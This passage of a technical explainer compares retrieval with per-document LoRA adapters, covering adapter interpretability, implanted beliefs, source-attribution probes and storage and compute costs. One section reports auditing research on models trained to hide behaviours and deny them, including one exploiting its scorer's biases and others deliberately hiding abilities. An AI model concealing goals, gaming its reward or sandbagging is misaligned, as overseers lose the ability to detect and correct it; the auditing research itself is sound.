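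On average they were, but the two groups of scores overlapped heavily. When the researchers instead compared the vectors that the model computes while reading the same passages, the groups separated clearly. The adapters had evidently not captured much of what distinguishes one passage from another. The adapters that Dynamic Parametric RAG generates, described earlier as nearly identical for unrelated articles, showed practically no difference between the two groups.

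Comparing raw weights can also hide similarities. If every number in both A and B changes sign, the product $AB^{\top}$ stays the same, so the adapter has the same effect, but the new matrices have a cosine similarity of −1 to the originals. The overlap among the trained adapters is therefore weak evidence about how much they contain. The generated adapters are nearly identical, which is stronger evidence, especially since they also failed to improve the models' answers about the news.

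Tang and colleagues also measured which layers the adapters affect. At each layer, they translated the model's internal vector into probabilities for the next token, once before and once after the feed-forward block. The score for layer l is the distance between the two distributions:

$$P^{l}=\mathrm{JSD}\big(q(h^{l}_{\text{in}})\ \big\|\ q(h^{l}_{\text{out}})\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is zero when the distributions are identical. If "30" and "60" each have a probability of 0.5 before the block, and "60" has a probability of 0.9 after it, the JSD is about 0.10.

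With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, adapters raised the average score, almost entirely in the last layers. The researchers infer that adapters hold the gist of a document, which influences the answer late in the computation. But the score doesn't show what changed. It would also be 0.10 if "30" had risen to 0.9. An adapter that taught the model only to give short answers might raise it too, and the comparison didn't include one.

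A classifier can extract some information from the weights directly. *W2T* (2026) reports experiments in which a simple classifier, given only an adapter's weights, predicted attributes of the adapter's training data, such as facial features in photographs or the traits of bird species. Such a classifier might show the auditor that an adapter is about returns, if returns were one of its categories. It couldn't give her the number of days unless each possible number were a separate category.

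### Describing an adapter in words

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained models to describe their own adapters. In one experiment, they proceeded as follows:

1. A language model wrote 8,860 news headlines, such as one about a dragon boat race in Vancouver, and 100 stories for each. The stories spread the headline's content over the whole text and never stated it in one sentence.
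2. The researchers trained a separate rank-8 adapter on the stories for each headline.
3. They trained one more adapter, the describer, to work together with any of the others. With both loaded, the model had to answer the question "What news headline have you been trained on?"

If $\Delta\theta_i$ is the adapter for headline $y_i$ and q is the question, the third step minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log P\big(y_i\mid q;\ \theta+\Delta\theta_i+\Delta\theta_{\text{describer}}\big)$$

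and changes only the describer.

Goel and colleagues tested the describer on 100 adapters it had not seen in training. A language model graded the headlines from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true ones. The average was 4.22 with Qwen3-4B and 4.56 with Gemma3-4B, compared with 1.00 when the models answered the question without a describer. These are good results for recovering the gist, which is what 100 stories about the same event have in common.

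Each describer worked only on the kind of adapter it was trained on. In a second experiment, each adapter made the model bring up a particular topic, but only after a secret three-digit code. A describer trained on these adapters named the topic well, scoring 4.76 and 4.82. When the researchers tested each describer on the other experiment's adapters, the scores fell to between 1.08 and 1.25. Describers trained to state the code instead of the topic got none of 100 codes right with any of the five models tested.

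The code is the closest match in these experiments to a return period, because one wrong digit makes either answer useless. But the adapters trained the model to recognise the code in a prompt, not to produce it, and Goel and colleagues suspect that inputs are harder to recover than outputs. A describer trained on handbook adapters might therefore do better with "60 days" than the describer in these experiments did with the codes.

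In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used the same idea with more varied training data and a model of 70 billion parameters. They tested it on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that each have a hidden behaviour, such as promoting Russia's interests, and were trained to deny it. An AI agent questioned each model and made ten guesses about the behaviour. When the agent used the describer, at least one guess was right in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The describer produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models. In a separate test with three Qwen models, the accuracy of the models' self-descriptions rose with size, from 37.7% at 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% at 14 billion.

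These descriptions can be incomplete or false. One model had learned dozens of ways to exploit the biases of the system that scored it. With the describer, its answers disclosed 16 of 52 but never mentioned the goal behind them. In another test, Shenoy and colleagues measured how often models' answers stated that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities. The rate was 33.0% for two models that were doing so and 15.8% for AuditBench models that were not. The study covers behaviours, so it doesn't show whether a larger describer could report the facts in a document.

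Other methods examine a model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute for each token. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the original and the fine-tuned model on 10,000 unrelated texts and averaged the difference at each of the first five tokens:

$$\bar\delta_j=\text{average of}\ \big(h_j^{\text{fine-tuned}}-h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

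They then translated this average into words. For a model trained on false advice about baking cakes, the words included "Culinary" and "masterful". They also added the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. With the average added, the model began to write about cake when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

An AI agent received these results for 33 fine-tuned models and could ask each model five questions. It identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases, but its description earned a grade of at least 4 out of 5 in only 30%. For a model trained on documents about cake baking, naming that subject was enough for a 2, and higher grades required specific claims from the documents, such as baking at 450 °F. An agent that had no activations but could ask 50 questions identified the subject in 39% of cases and earned at least a 4 in 1%.

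The trace comes from training on a single subject. It weakened considerably when Minder and colleagues added one unrelated text for every ten training documents. When they added as many unrelated texts as training documents, the agent's average grade was no longer above 2, although the models still learned the false facts to some degree. An adapter for one handbook passage is trained only on that passage, so its trace should be easier to read. But Minder and colleagues also found that fewer training samples leave a weaker trace, and Parametric RAG uses only three.

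The auditor may want to ask her own question, such as "Does this adapter contain information about Maria Keller?" *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes oracles, which are models trained to answer free-form questions about another model's activations. The researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples from a base model and could then use it on fine-tuned versions without further training. Training an 8-billion-parameter oracle took 10 GPU-hours, and a company would need only one for all its adapters.

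However, if the oracle doesn't mention Keller, her name could still be in the adapter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) examines oracles' blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes information present in the activations from information the oracle can put into words.

### Does the model accept what it has learned?

A model may repeat the 60-day rule from its adapter when asked, but not use it anywhere else. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, call this difference "belief depth". They test whether a model uses a fact in related tasks, stands by it when challenged, and represents it in its activations the same way as things it learned in its original training. "Belief" here refers only to these measurements.

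The researchers gave 24 false facts to Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that cakes bake at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each fact, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that assumed it was true, including news articles and textbook passages. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web texts. For comparison, they also tried stating the fact in the prompt, using the most convincing of 20 versions, and a method that edits the weights directly.

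To test related tasks, they asked for things like code for a smart oven or an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. To test the model under challenge, they told it that it had learned something false and should rely on common sense, or had a second model argue against it for four turns. Direct editing did poorly throughout. The other two methods compare as follows:

| Test | Fact in the prompt | Fact trained in |
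|---|---|---|
| Related tasks | The model usually uses the fact | The model usually uses the fact |
| Challenge and debate | The model often gives it up | The model usually keeps it |
| Probe for true and false statements | Reads the fact as true | Reads the fact as true |
| Probe trained to find implanted falsehoods | Detects the fact | Detects all but the most plausible facts |

Facts that contradict basic knowledge, such as a new law of gravity, did worse with both methods.

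A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. The researchers trained the one in the third row on ordinary true and false statements. For the fourth row, they put 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller Llama model, trained a probe to tell true statements from false ones, including the implanted ones, and tested it on subjects left out of its training. The probe missed all the trained-in facts about events after the model's training cutoff, and three of five about earlier events that were conceivable but false. When a probe does detect an implanted falsehood, that doesn't prove the model disbelieves it, because the synthetic documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and the probe may have picked up on those.

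A new return period is plausible and recent, like the facts that the model accepted most fully. But the model trained on 40,000 documents about each fact, whereas a Parametric RAG adapter trains on three short sequences. The experiment therefore shows that weights can hold a fact firmly, but it doesn't show that an ordinary document adapter does. In the conflict tests described earlier, adapters often failed to change the answer.

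The results under challenge come only from false facts, so the opponent in the debate was right, and a model that gave up a claim from its prompt was giving up a mistake. A customer who wrongly insists on 30 days has a weaker case than that opponent, and Slocum and colleagues didn't test how well a model defends a true rule in its prompt. If the company later changes the period again, a model that has firmly accepted the 60-day rule may also defend it against anyone who tries to correct the model.

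Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to make a model accept facts in its prompt as readily as facts it was trained on. They trained Qwen3-8B on synthetic documents about many different facts, with each document's fact in a marked field at the start of the prompt. They then put new false facts in that field and counted how often the model acted on a fact without citing the prompt as its source.

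The original model did this in 9% of its answers to simple questions. The figure rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The new facts came from the same generator as the training facts, so other facts may be harder. Models trained on a single fact still resisted objections better, but they lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones, such as the mineral "orrenite". The model trained on many facts kept most of that ability.

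To look for hidden disbelief, Sutradhar and Roger measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared in the middle layers while the model answered. A false statement in the prompt raised this signal well above its usual level in the original model, but in the trained model the signal was about as low as for a true statement. The difference between knowledge in the prompt and knowledge in the weights therefore depends partly on how developers trained the model to treat its prompt.

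The researchers want test models that treat the fact as their own knowledge, so they count an answer as a failure if it names the prompt as its source. A company, however, wants answers to name their source. When the original model's answers followed a fact in the prompt, they almost always cited the prompt, and the training largely removed these citations.

### Telling the document from the weights

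If the handbook gives 30 days and the base model would have answered 30 days anyway, the answer doesn't show which one supplied it. The source matters in law as well as in engineering. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) opens with a case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misled about refunds. The study looks for evidence of the source in the model's hidden states (also called activations).

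The researchers first needed answers with a known source. They took names from Wikipedia passages and asked the model for each name in three ways, without showing it the passage. They removed the names the model could supply from the passages, so that a correct answer had to come from the weights, and left in the names it couldn't, so that the answer had to come from the text. The model then completed a sentence with the name, and the researchers saved its hidden states at the first token it generated.

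On about 25,000 such examples for each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they trained a probe of this form:

$$p=\sigma\Big(w\cdot\sum_{l}\alpha_l h_l+b\Big)$$

Here $h_l$ is the hidden state at layer l, and the weights $\alpha_l$ determine how much each layer counts. Training sets $\alpha_l$, w and b. The function σ turns the result into a probability p that the answer came from the model's weights.

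On new examples, the probe told the two sources apart with an F1 score of 0.91 to 0.92. A classifier that saw only the passages scored up to 0.68, because widely known names tend to appear in different kinds of text from obscure ones. The hidden states therefore contain information about the source, but part of the probe's score could come from such clues in the passages. Without retraining, the probe was 92% to nearly 100% accurate on two other question sets.

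Brink and colleagues also tried cases that might mislead it:

| Situation | Result |
|---|---|
| The model knows the answer and gets an irrelevant passage | The probe points to the weights in 92% of cases |
| The model knows the answer, and an unrelated passage happens to contain the same words | The probe scores 0.72, where guessing gives about 0.5 |
| The passage contradicts what the model knows | F1 is between 0.77 and 0.81 |
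| The passage and the weights both contain the answer | The probe points to the passage in 87.1% of cases |

The last row, the handbook case, is the only one without a known right answer. Brink and colleagues conclude that models usually rely on the passage when they also have the knowledge in their weights. But they trained the probe only on cases with a single source, and the second row shows that matching words in a passage can mislead it. The 87.1% could partly reflect the same error.

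A company that runs an open-weight model could still use the probe to flag answers for checking when the search returned a relevant passage but the probe indicates that the model answered from its weights. In the experiments, the error rate rose by up to about 70% when the model relied on an irrelevant passage and by about 30% when it ignored a relevant one. Each model needs its own probe, and the method works best for short factual answers such as names.

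If the model uses document adapters, the auditor can't answer her question with the probe, because the adapter and the base model are both weights and the probe wasn't trained to distinguish them. She would have to swap adapters and compare the answers, as described in the previous section.

### Asking the model where its answer came from

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines how a model replies when asked where its answer came from. They gave four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters a one-sentence document and a question, such as one about the capital of France. After each model answered, they asked it whether the answer came from the document or from its own knowledge.

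The researchers removed or altered keys and values stored in the model's memory of the conversation, after the answer and before this second question. This changes what the model can look back on without changing the words of the conversation.

| Change made after the answer | Share of source reports that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove the document's keys and values | 0% |
| Replace them with those of a different document | 0% |
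| Replace those of the question and answer with ones from a run where the answer had the other source | 100% |
| Shift the question's and answer's values in a direction linked to the source (two smaller models) | 98.9–100% |

In one case, the document gave Tokyo as the capital of France, and the model answered "Tokyo". The researchers then replaced the document with a sentence about Canada. The model could quote the new sentence but still attributed "Tokyo" to the document. So the model doesn't recheck its answer against the document when asked about the source.

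The third row rules out the explanation that the model bases its report only on the words of the answer and the document in the prompt. In each pair of runs, the model gave the same answer, such as "Paris", once with a document that contained it and once with an irrelevant one. When the researchers copied the keys and values of the question and answer from one run to the other, the report matched the run they were copied from. The text had not changed, so the report must depend on something the model stored while it was answering.

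The stored information is also connected to which source the model uses. When the researchers applied the same shift, somewhat more weakly, while the model was answering, many answers switched between the document's version and the one in the weights. Shifting towards the weights switched 71% of answers with the OLMo model and 51% with the Qwen model. Shifting towards the document switched 85% and 73%. The instructions in the prompt favoured the opposite source each time. Random shifts of the same size changed at most 4.1% of answers, apart from 24% for OLMo towards the document.

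These results make a model's report more credible than an explanation it invents afterwards, but they don't show how often the report is right. Afendulev and colleagues kept only runs in which the model gave both the expected answer and the expected report, so the 100% in the table is a rate of change, not an accuracy score. They used one wording of the source question and have not tested how reliable the reports are in real retrieval systems.

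It is also unclear whether the stored information records that the model used the document or only that a relevant document was there. When the document said "The capital of France is Paris", the models were expected to report that the answer came from the document, although they could name the capital without it. If a customer asks where "30 days" comes from, the assistant will probably name the handbook, whether or not the passage affected the answer.

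### The part of the model that retrieval leaves hidden

With retrieval, an auditor can read the handbook, but the base model's weights stay as opaque as before. The weights may contain other shops' return rules, and the model can answer from those rules at any time. Brink and colleagues point out that retrieval gives the model the evidence but can't guarantee that the model uses it. A readable corpus could even mislead an auditor who reads the correct rule and assumes that the answers follow it.

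One reply is that the adapter design uses the same base model. Storing the handbook in adapters doesn't make the base weights any easier to read, and it adds more weights that nobody can read. The designs differ only in how they store the documents that the company adds, which it writes, updates and is responsible for. The auditor can check every word of these documents in a corpus. With the methods for describing weights, she could learn at best that an adapter is about returns.

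Readable text also makes it easier to test the hidden part by changing a passage, as described in the previous section. The auditor only has to edit "60 days" to "75 days" in a test copy of the system and ask the question again. If the passage were stored in an adapter, she would have to train a new adapter on the changed passage. If the answer stayed at 60, she couldn't tell whether the model had ignored the new adapter or the training had failed to store the new number.

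The reply covers what the company has stored, but not how the model uses it. The interpretability ratings by Tang and colleagues, which favour ordinary RAG, don't separate the two. The ratings are fair for the stored documents, but even an auditor who can read the whole handbook has to use a probe or change a passage to find out whether the model relied on the handbook.

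## What does each design cost to store, run and move to a new model?

For a collection the size of Wikipedia, document adapters need at least a thousand times as much storage as the text and its search index. But the model doesn't have to read retrieved passages with every question, which saves computation if people ask often about documents that rarely change. Changing the model cancels that saving, because an adapter works only with the model it was trained on, while the text can be used with any model.

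### The size of an adapter

Su and colleagues calculate the number of values in an adapter as

$$2nr(h+l)$$

where n is the number of layers, r the rank, and h and l the two widths of a feed-forward matrix. The 2 stands for two adapted matrices per layer. For Llama-3-8B at rank 2, the formula gives the 2.36 million numbers mentioned earlier, which take 4.72 MB at 16 bits each.

However, Llama-3-8B has three feed-forward matrices in each layer (gate, up and down). Su and colleagues write that they adapt the feed-forward matrices and mention no exception, and Tang and colleagues, who follow their settings, count all three. With all three, the adapter holds 3.54 million numbers and takes 7.08 MB, so the handbook's 50 adapters need 354 MB instead of 236 MB.

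Published figures for Qwen2.5-1.5B differ for a similar reason. Tang and colleagues count 1.76 million numbers per adapter, while Tan and colleagues count 3.53 million, the figure given earlier. Tan and colleagues count A and B separately, although the sum of the two widths already covers both, so their figure is double the correct one. Both groups still report 6.73 MB because Tang and colleagues assume 32 bits per number and Tan and colleagues assume 16.

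### Storing Wikipedia

Su and colleagues searched a copy of Wikipedia cut into passages of 100 words. Vladimir Karpukhin and colleagues, who prepared this collection in 2020, counted 21,015,324 passages. The text takes about 13 GB, or 620 bytes per passage. A vector index adds one vector for each passage. With 1,024 numbers per vector, the length that Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used, and four bytes per number, the vectors take

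$$21{,}015{,}324 \times 1{,}024 \times 4 \approx 86\ \text{GB}$$

| Stored for all 21 million passages | Size |
|---|---|
| Text | 13 GB |
| Vectors | 86 GB |
| Rank-2 adapters for Llama-3-8B, two matrices per layer | 99 TB |
| Rank-2 adapters for Llama-3-8B, three matrices per layer | 149 TB |

The adapters are 1,000 to 1,500 times as large as the text and vectors together, and Parametric RAG needs the index as well.

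The gap is wider with BM25. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) measured the combined size of a BM25 index and its passages on parts of Wikipedia with up to 652 million tokens. They took 3.5 to 3.7 bytes per token, and this stayed nearly constant as the collection grew. At about 135 tokens per passage, all of Wikipedia would need roughly 10 GB, less than the uncompressed text.

The same study also measured a larger searchable store, which keeps a vector for every token instead of every passage. This store uses 2d + 4 bytes per token, where d is the length of the vector. With d = 4,096, Wikipedia would need about 23 TB, a sixth of the space the larger adapters need.

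### Longer documents

An adapter's size depends on its rank and the model, not on the document's length. Text takes about 4.5 bytes per token, and one vector per 512-token chunk, with some overlap between chunks, adds about 9 more. A document would need roughly half a million tokens for its text and vectors to take as much space as a 7.08 MB adapter, and nobody has shown that a rank-2 adapter can hold that much text.

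Researchers raise the rank for longer documents. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues used rank 64 on all three feed-forward matrices of Qwen3-8B, which requires storing 113 million numbers, or 226 MB, per document. The table compares this with the other ways of storing two of their document types. The cached representations are half the size of the document's full keys and values.

| | Earnings report (1,026 tokens) | Patient record (11,700 tokens) |
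|---|---|---|
| Text and vectors | 17 kB | 159 kB |
| Rank-64 adapter | 226 MB | 226 MB |
| Cached representation | 76 MB | 863 MB |
| Adapter compared with text and vectors | 13,400 times as large | 1,400 times as large |

The adapter is larger than the short document's cached representation and about a quarter the size of the long document's. In both cases, it is more than a thousand times as large as the text.

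Doc-to-LoRA, the hypernetwork from Charakorn and colleagues, needs less storage. It adapts one matrix per layer and adds rank 8 for every 8,000-token chunk, so its adapters grow with the document. With Gemma-2-2B, each full chunk adds about 4.8 MB, some 45 times the size of the chunk's text and vectors. The hypernetwork has 309 million parameters, which take another 618 MB at 16 bits each.

### Compressing adapters and indexes

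Rounding the numbers in the adapters to 4 bits would shrink the adapters from 149 TB to 37 TB. Reducing them to rank 1 with one bit per number would probably destroy most of what they had learned, and they would still take up 4.6 TB, 47 times as much as the uncompressed text and vectors.

Compression can shrink the vectors too. Lewis and colleagues needed about 100 GB of memory for their Wikipedia index in 2020 and later compressed it to 36 GB. At one bit per number, the vectors in the table above would take 2.7 GB, though such coarse rounding can make the search less accurate.

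Sharing adapters saves far more storage than rounding their weights. Su, Mo and colleagues report that Poly-PRAG, their method with a small set of shared adapters, needed 218 MB for HotpotQA with Llama-3-8B, compared with 24 GB for separate adapters. They used 8 shared adapters in this comparison but 20 in their main accuracy tests, and 20 would take about 545 MB. The 24 GB is also hard to explain, because they say it covers 300 documents, which would mean 80 MB each, over ten times the size calculated above.

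Poly-PRAG's storage still grows with the collection, because every document has its own routing weights. At 20 weights in each of 32 layers, they take at least 1,280 bytes per document, or 27 GB for Wikipedia's 21 million passages. That would be manageable, but the experiments don't show that 20 adapters could hold facts from so many passages.

A hypernetwork removes the need to store adapters. Tan and colleagues compare a 7.71 MB network with 672 MB of adapters for 300 test questions. At 6.73 MB each, 672 MB is only about 100 adapters, whereas 300 questions with three passages each can require 900, which Tang and colleagues put at nearly 6 GB. Tan and colleagues used a 123 MB version of the network in their main experiments, but the 7.71 MB version scored slightly higher on ComplexWebQuestions, 32.7 against 31.9.

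### When does an adapter repay the cost of making it?

Su and colleagues measure computation in document lengths, where one unit is the work of passing a document through the model once. Preparing an adapter takes 12 units:

1. The model reads the passage and writes the rewrite and the questions, which together are about twice as long as the passage. This takes 3 units.
2. Training passes text three times as long as the passage through the model, for another 3 units.
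3. Training then works backwards through the same text to calculate the changes to the adapter. This costs twice as much as the forward pass, or 6 units.

An adapter takes 12 units to make and saves one unit each time the search selects its passage, because the model no longer reads the text. It therefore has to be used more than 12 times to produce a net saving. If the passage changes after ten uses, the adapter has saved two units less than it took to make, and its replacement takes another 12.

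For a whole collection, let N be the number of passages, R the number of times a passage is revised, Q the number of questions and t the number of passages retrieved for each question. Adapters save computation if

$$Q\,t > 12\,(N+R), \qquad\text{or}\qquad Q > \frac{12}{t}\,(N+R)$$

Su and colleagues assume six retrieved passages and no revisions, and conclude that there must be more than twice as many questions as documents. With R revisions to N documents, the number of questions Q must exceed 2(N + R). But in their experiments they retrieve only three passages, which halves the saving per question and raises the threshold to 4(N + R).

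If the company revises ten of the handbook's 50 passages every month, N + R is 170 over a year, and adapters save computation after 680 questions. A shop that answers questions every day easily exceeds that number. For Wikipedia, the threshold would be 84 million questions even if no article changed. An adapter for a passage that nobody asks about wastes the computation used to make it, but an operator can avoid much of this waste by making adapters only for popular documents.

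The 12 units may be an underestimate. Each of the three training sequences contains the whole rewrite, so the rewrite alone accounts for three document lengths. If the questions and answers together are as long as the passage, as step 1 implies, training processes four lengths instead of three. The total then rises to 15 units, and the threshold with three passages becomes 5(N + R).

Prompt caching raises it further. A server with a prompt cache keeps the keys and values of text that it has already processed and reuses them when another prompt begins with the same text. If f is the share of the reading cost that remains, each question saves only ft units, and the condition becomes

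$$Q > \frac{12}{f\,t}\,(N+R)$$

The table gives the number of questions needed for each passage that the operator prepares or revises:

| Reading cost that remains | Six passages retrieved | Three passages retrieved |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (no caching) | 2 | 4 |
| Half | 4 | 8 |
| A tenth | 20 | 40 |

Caching helps less when each question brings different passages in a different order, because the prompts then share little text at the start. But the whole handbook is only about 6,750 tokens, so the company can put all of it at the start of every prompt and skip the search. Llama-3-8B then processes the handbook once and keeps about 0.9 GB of keys and values in memory. Adapters would save almost no further processing of the handbook text, though the model still has to attend to it while it writes. The cache stays valid until the handbook changes, and then the server only has to process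 the new text once.

### How much time do adapters save?

Su and colleagues also timed Llama-3-8B on two sets of questions. They list the time for merging and loading the adapters separately from the time for answering:

| | 2WikiMultihopQA | ComplexWebQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Text in the prompt | 3.03 s | 2.82 s |
| Adapters, answering only | 2.34 s | 2.07 s |
| Adapters, including merging and loading | 2.66 s | 2.39 s |

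The reported 29% to 36% cut in time per question with adapters comes from dividing the longer time by the shorter one. As a share of the longer time, the reduction is 23% to 27% excluding loading time and 12% to 15% including it.

Much of this reduction may come from shorter answers. In Tan and colleagues' measurements with Qwen2.5-1.5B, answering a question took 1.20 seconds with text and 0.56 seconds with adapters. Their hypernetwork also has to pass the retrieved passages through the same model, which took only 0.13 seconds, so reading the passages explains about a fifth of the 0.64-second difference. The adapters' shorter answers probably explain much of the rest, because a model needs a separate calculation for every token it writes.

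Su, Mo and colleagues' timings fit this explanation. Poly-PRAG answered in 0.40 seconds, while the same model without any documents took 0.56 seconds. Neither had passages to read, so the difference must have another cause.

Training an adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B took 15.18 seconds. At a saving of 0.64 seconds per question, the adapter breaks even after about 24 questions, compared with 4 in the calculation above, which counted document lengths. If only the 0.13 seconds of reading counts as a saving, it breaks even after about 117. Training many adapters at once would probably use the hardware better and lower these figures, but including the loading time would raise them.

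A hypernetwork has to read a document before it can output an adapter, so the adapter saves no reading on the first question. If the server keeps the adapter, later questions can be answered without rereading the document. This suits users who ask several questions about one long document. On 2WikiMultihopQA, Doc-to-LoRA needed 11.5 GB of extra memory to produce an adapter, or 3.8 GB if it worked one layer at a time. Distillation with five practice questions needed 79 GB and took 73 seconds. Once the adapter was loaded, answering took less than 100 MB of extra memory, compared with about 1 GB with the document in the prompt.

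### Loading adapters and serving many users

The 0.32 seconds that Su and colleagues needed for merging and loading is far more than the amount of data requires. Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues loaded ten cached representations, 850 MiB in total, in 30 to 50 milliseconds. Processing the equivalent 120,000 tokens of text took 400 to 800 milliseconds. (They used H200 GPUs and probably several at once, since a single one would need about two seconds for this.)

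They didn't time LoRA adapters, but the transfer should work the same way. At that speed, three rank-2 adapters for Llama-3-8B, totaling 21 MB, would take about a millisecond, and three rank-64 adapters for Qwen3-8B would take 23 to 38 milliseconds. Su and colleagues likewise attribute their loading time to an inefficient implementation. Both estimates assume that the adapters are already in the server's main memory. A 149 TB collection would have to stay mostly on disks, which are slower.

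Adapters can take up less GPU memory than passages in the context. In Llama-3-8B, the keys and values for a 135-token passage take 17.7 MB, while the passage's adapter takes 7.08 MB. A server that answers many long-document questions at once can therefore save GPU memory with adapters, even though they need much more disk space than text.

Carraz Rakotonirina and colleagues conclude that methods that change the weights are the most efficient to run per question. Tang and colleagues report the opposite for busy servers, where loading and managing different adapters takes more time than the shorter prompts save. They disagree because they count different things. An adapter reduces the computation for a single question, but a server normally handles many questions together by passing them all through the same weights. It can't do this if it merges a different adapter into the weights for each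 question.

One remedy is to leave the adapters unmerged. The server computes Wv for all the questions together, then adds each question's own correction, $A(B^{\top}v)$. Punica, a system that Lequn Chen and colleagues presented in 2023, works this way. The corrections add about 0.2% to the multiplications in each feed-forward matrix of Llama-3-8B with three rank-2 adapters, and about 6% in Qwen3-8B with three rank-64 adapters. Poly-PRAG avoids the loading problem by keeping its shared adapters in memory and changing only how it mixes them.

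### Moving to a new model

An adapter is a correction to one set of weights. If the new model's matrices have different widths, the operator can't add the correction. If the widths are the same but the weights have changed, the operator can still add it, but the result may be wrong because the correction was trained to fit the old weights. Su and colleagues list this dependence on one model among the main limitations of their method.

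The operator therefore has to make every adapter again, but can reuse the rewrites and practice questions, since it hardly matters which model wrote them. A new adapter then costs 9 units instead of 12. With M changes of model, adapters save computation if

$$Q\,t > 12\,(N+R) + 9MN$$

In the handbook example, changing the model twice in a year raises the threshold from 680 questions to 980. For Wikipedia, each change would take one GPU about ten years, even with a model of only 1.5 billion parameters, at 15.18 seconds per passage. Distillation lets the operator reuse less of the preparation, because the new model has to produce the teacher's probabilities again.

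With a hypernetwork, most of the compute for migration goes into training the hypernetwork itself, and that amount doesn't depend on the size of the collection. Doc-to-LoRA trained for five days on eight GPUs, or 960 GPU-hours. Training separate adapters for about 230,000 passages, at 15.18 seconds each, would take as long. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different models and hardware, but it suggests that a hypernetwork makes little sense for migrating a single handbook.

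A text corpus needs no conversion when the language model changes, so the operator only has to check that the new model uses the passages properly. The operator can also send the passages to a commercial model whose weights it can't access, while an adapter requires a provider that lets customers load one.

If the operator replaces the encoder that made the vectors in a search index, new question vectors can't be compared with the old passage vectors. Software must then encode the whole collection again, which takes one pass over the text. Making new adapters for an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 870 times as much computation as this pass does with a 110-million-parameter encoder, the size that Lewis and colleagues used. With an 8-billion-parameter encoder, it takes only 12 times as much. BM25 has no encoder, so it needs no new index. Parametric RAG uses the same search, so it requires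 the same indexing work.

### Transferring adapters between models

Some researchers have tried to move an adapter to a new model without the original training data. *Trans-LoRA* (Runqian Wang and colleagues, 2024) has a language model write new examples of a task, filters them, and uses the old model with its adapter to teach a new adapter for another model. *PortLLM* (2024) adds the old adapter unchanged to an updated version of the same model. Both studies transferred skills, such as solving mathematics problems, not the contents of documents. An operator who still has the handbook can train the new adapter on its text, which also avoids the risk of copying the old adapter's mistakes.

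Charakorn and colleagues tried something related. One model, Gemma-3-4B, read the document, and the hypernetwork turned its internal states into an adapter for another, Gemma-2-2B. The table shows how much of its score with the text in the prompt Gemma-2-2B reached with the adapter alone:

| Model that reads the document | SQuAD | DROP | ROPES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B itself | 81.4% | 65.5% | 90.6% |
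| Gemma-3-4B | 70.5% | 56.8% | 77.2% |

Gemma-3-4B can also process images, which Gemma-2-2B can't. When Gemma-3-4B processed a photograph and the hypernetwork turned the resulting internal states into an adapter for Gemma-2-2B, that model chose the correct category out of ten 75% of the time, although the hypernetwork had been trained only on text. Information can therefore pass from one model's internal states into another model's weights. Existing adapters still can't be moved to a new model this way, because the researchers had to train a hypernetwork for this pair of models, and each new adapter has to be made from the original document.

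## What changes when adapters and retrieved text are used together?

A model given both a passage's text and its adapter usually answers somewhat more accurately than one given only the text. Much of the gain seems to come from training the adapter to answer questions, though the share varies by model. The operator must also maintain two copies of every fact. Some designs avoid this by storing different knowledge in the weights and in the corpus, and others send adapters to places where the text isn't allowed.

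### Accuracy with both copies

In the combined design, the search picks passages as usual. The system puts their text c in the prompt and adds their adapters to the weights, so the model picks the answer y that maximises

$$P(y \mid c, q;\ \theta+\Delta\theta)$$

Tang and colleagues tried adapters and retrieved text together on their news articles from 2025, where adapters alone had added only 2 to 5 points. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column uses adapters from the Dynamic Parametric RAG hypernetwork, which wasn't available for the largest model.

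| Model | Text | Text and trained adapters | Text and generated adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 64.2 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 64.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 69.8 | 77.2 | – |

The largest model gained 6.0 points on questions about single facts and 8.7 on questions that required several facts. On the four Wikipedia question sets, with passages chosen by BM25, using adapters with the text instead of the text alone raised average accuracy by about 3 points for each model.

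Su and colleagues had already found that combining text and adapters beat using either alone in 11 of 12 comparisons, measured by F1. Zhu and colleagues' rerun gave less consistent results. With Llama-3-8B on 2WikiMultihopQA, F1 was 35.5 with text, 37.1 with adapters and 42.4 with both. But with Qwen2.5-1.5B on ComplexWebQuestions, it was 31.5 with text, 32.7 with adapters and only 21.5 with both, a drop they don't explain. For the same model and question set, Tang and colleagues report that adding adapters to text raised accuracy from 23.3% to 29.0%. Part of this disagreement could come from F1's penalty for long answers.

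### How much of the gain comes from the document?

Tang and colleagues also combined the text with the general question-answering adapter described earlier. If practice in answering questions were all that mattered, this adapter should help as much as the ones for the right passages. They gave the models the correct passages and measured accuracy in percent:

| Model and question set | Text | Text and general adapter | Text and document adapters |
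|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 39.3 | 45.7 | 46.0 |
| Llama 1B, HotpotQA | 63.7 | 63.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B, 2WikiMultihopQA | 28.3 | 47.3 | 40.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, HotpotQA | 53.7 | 63.0 | 67.0 |
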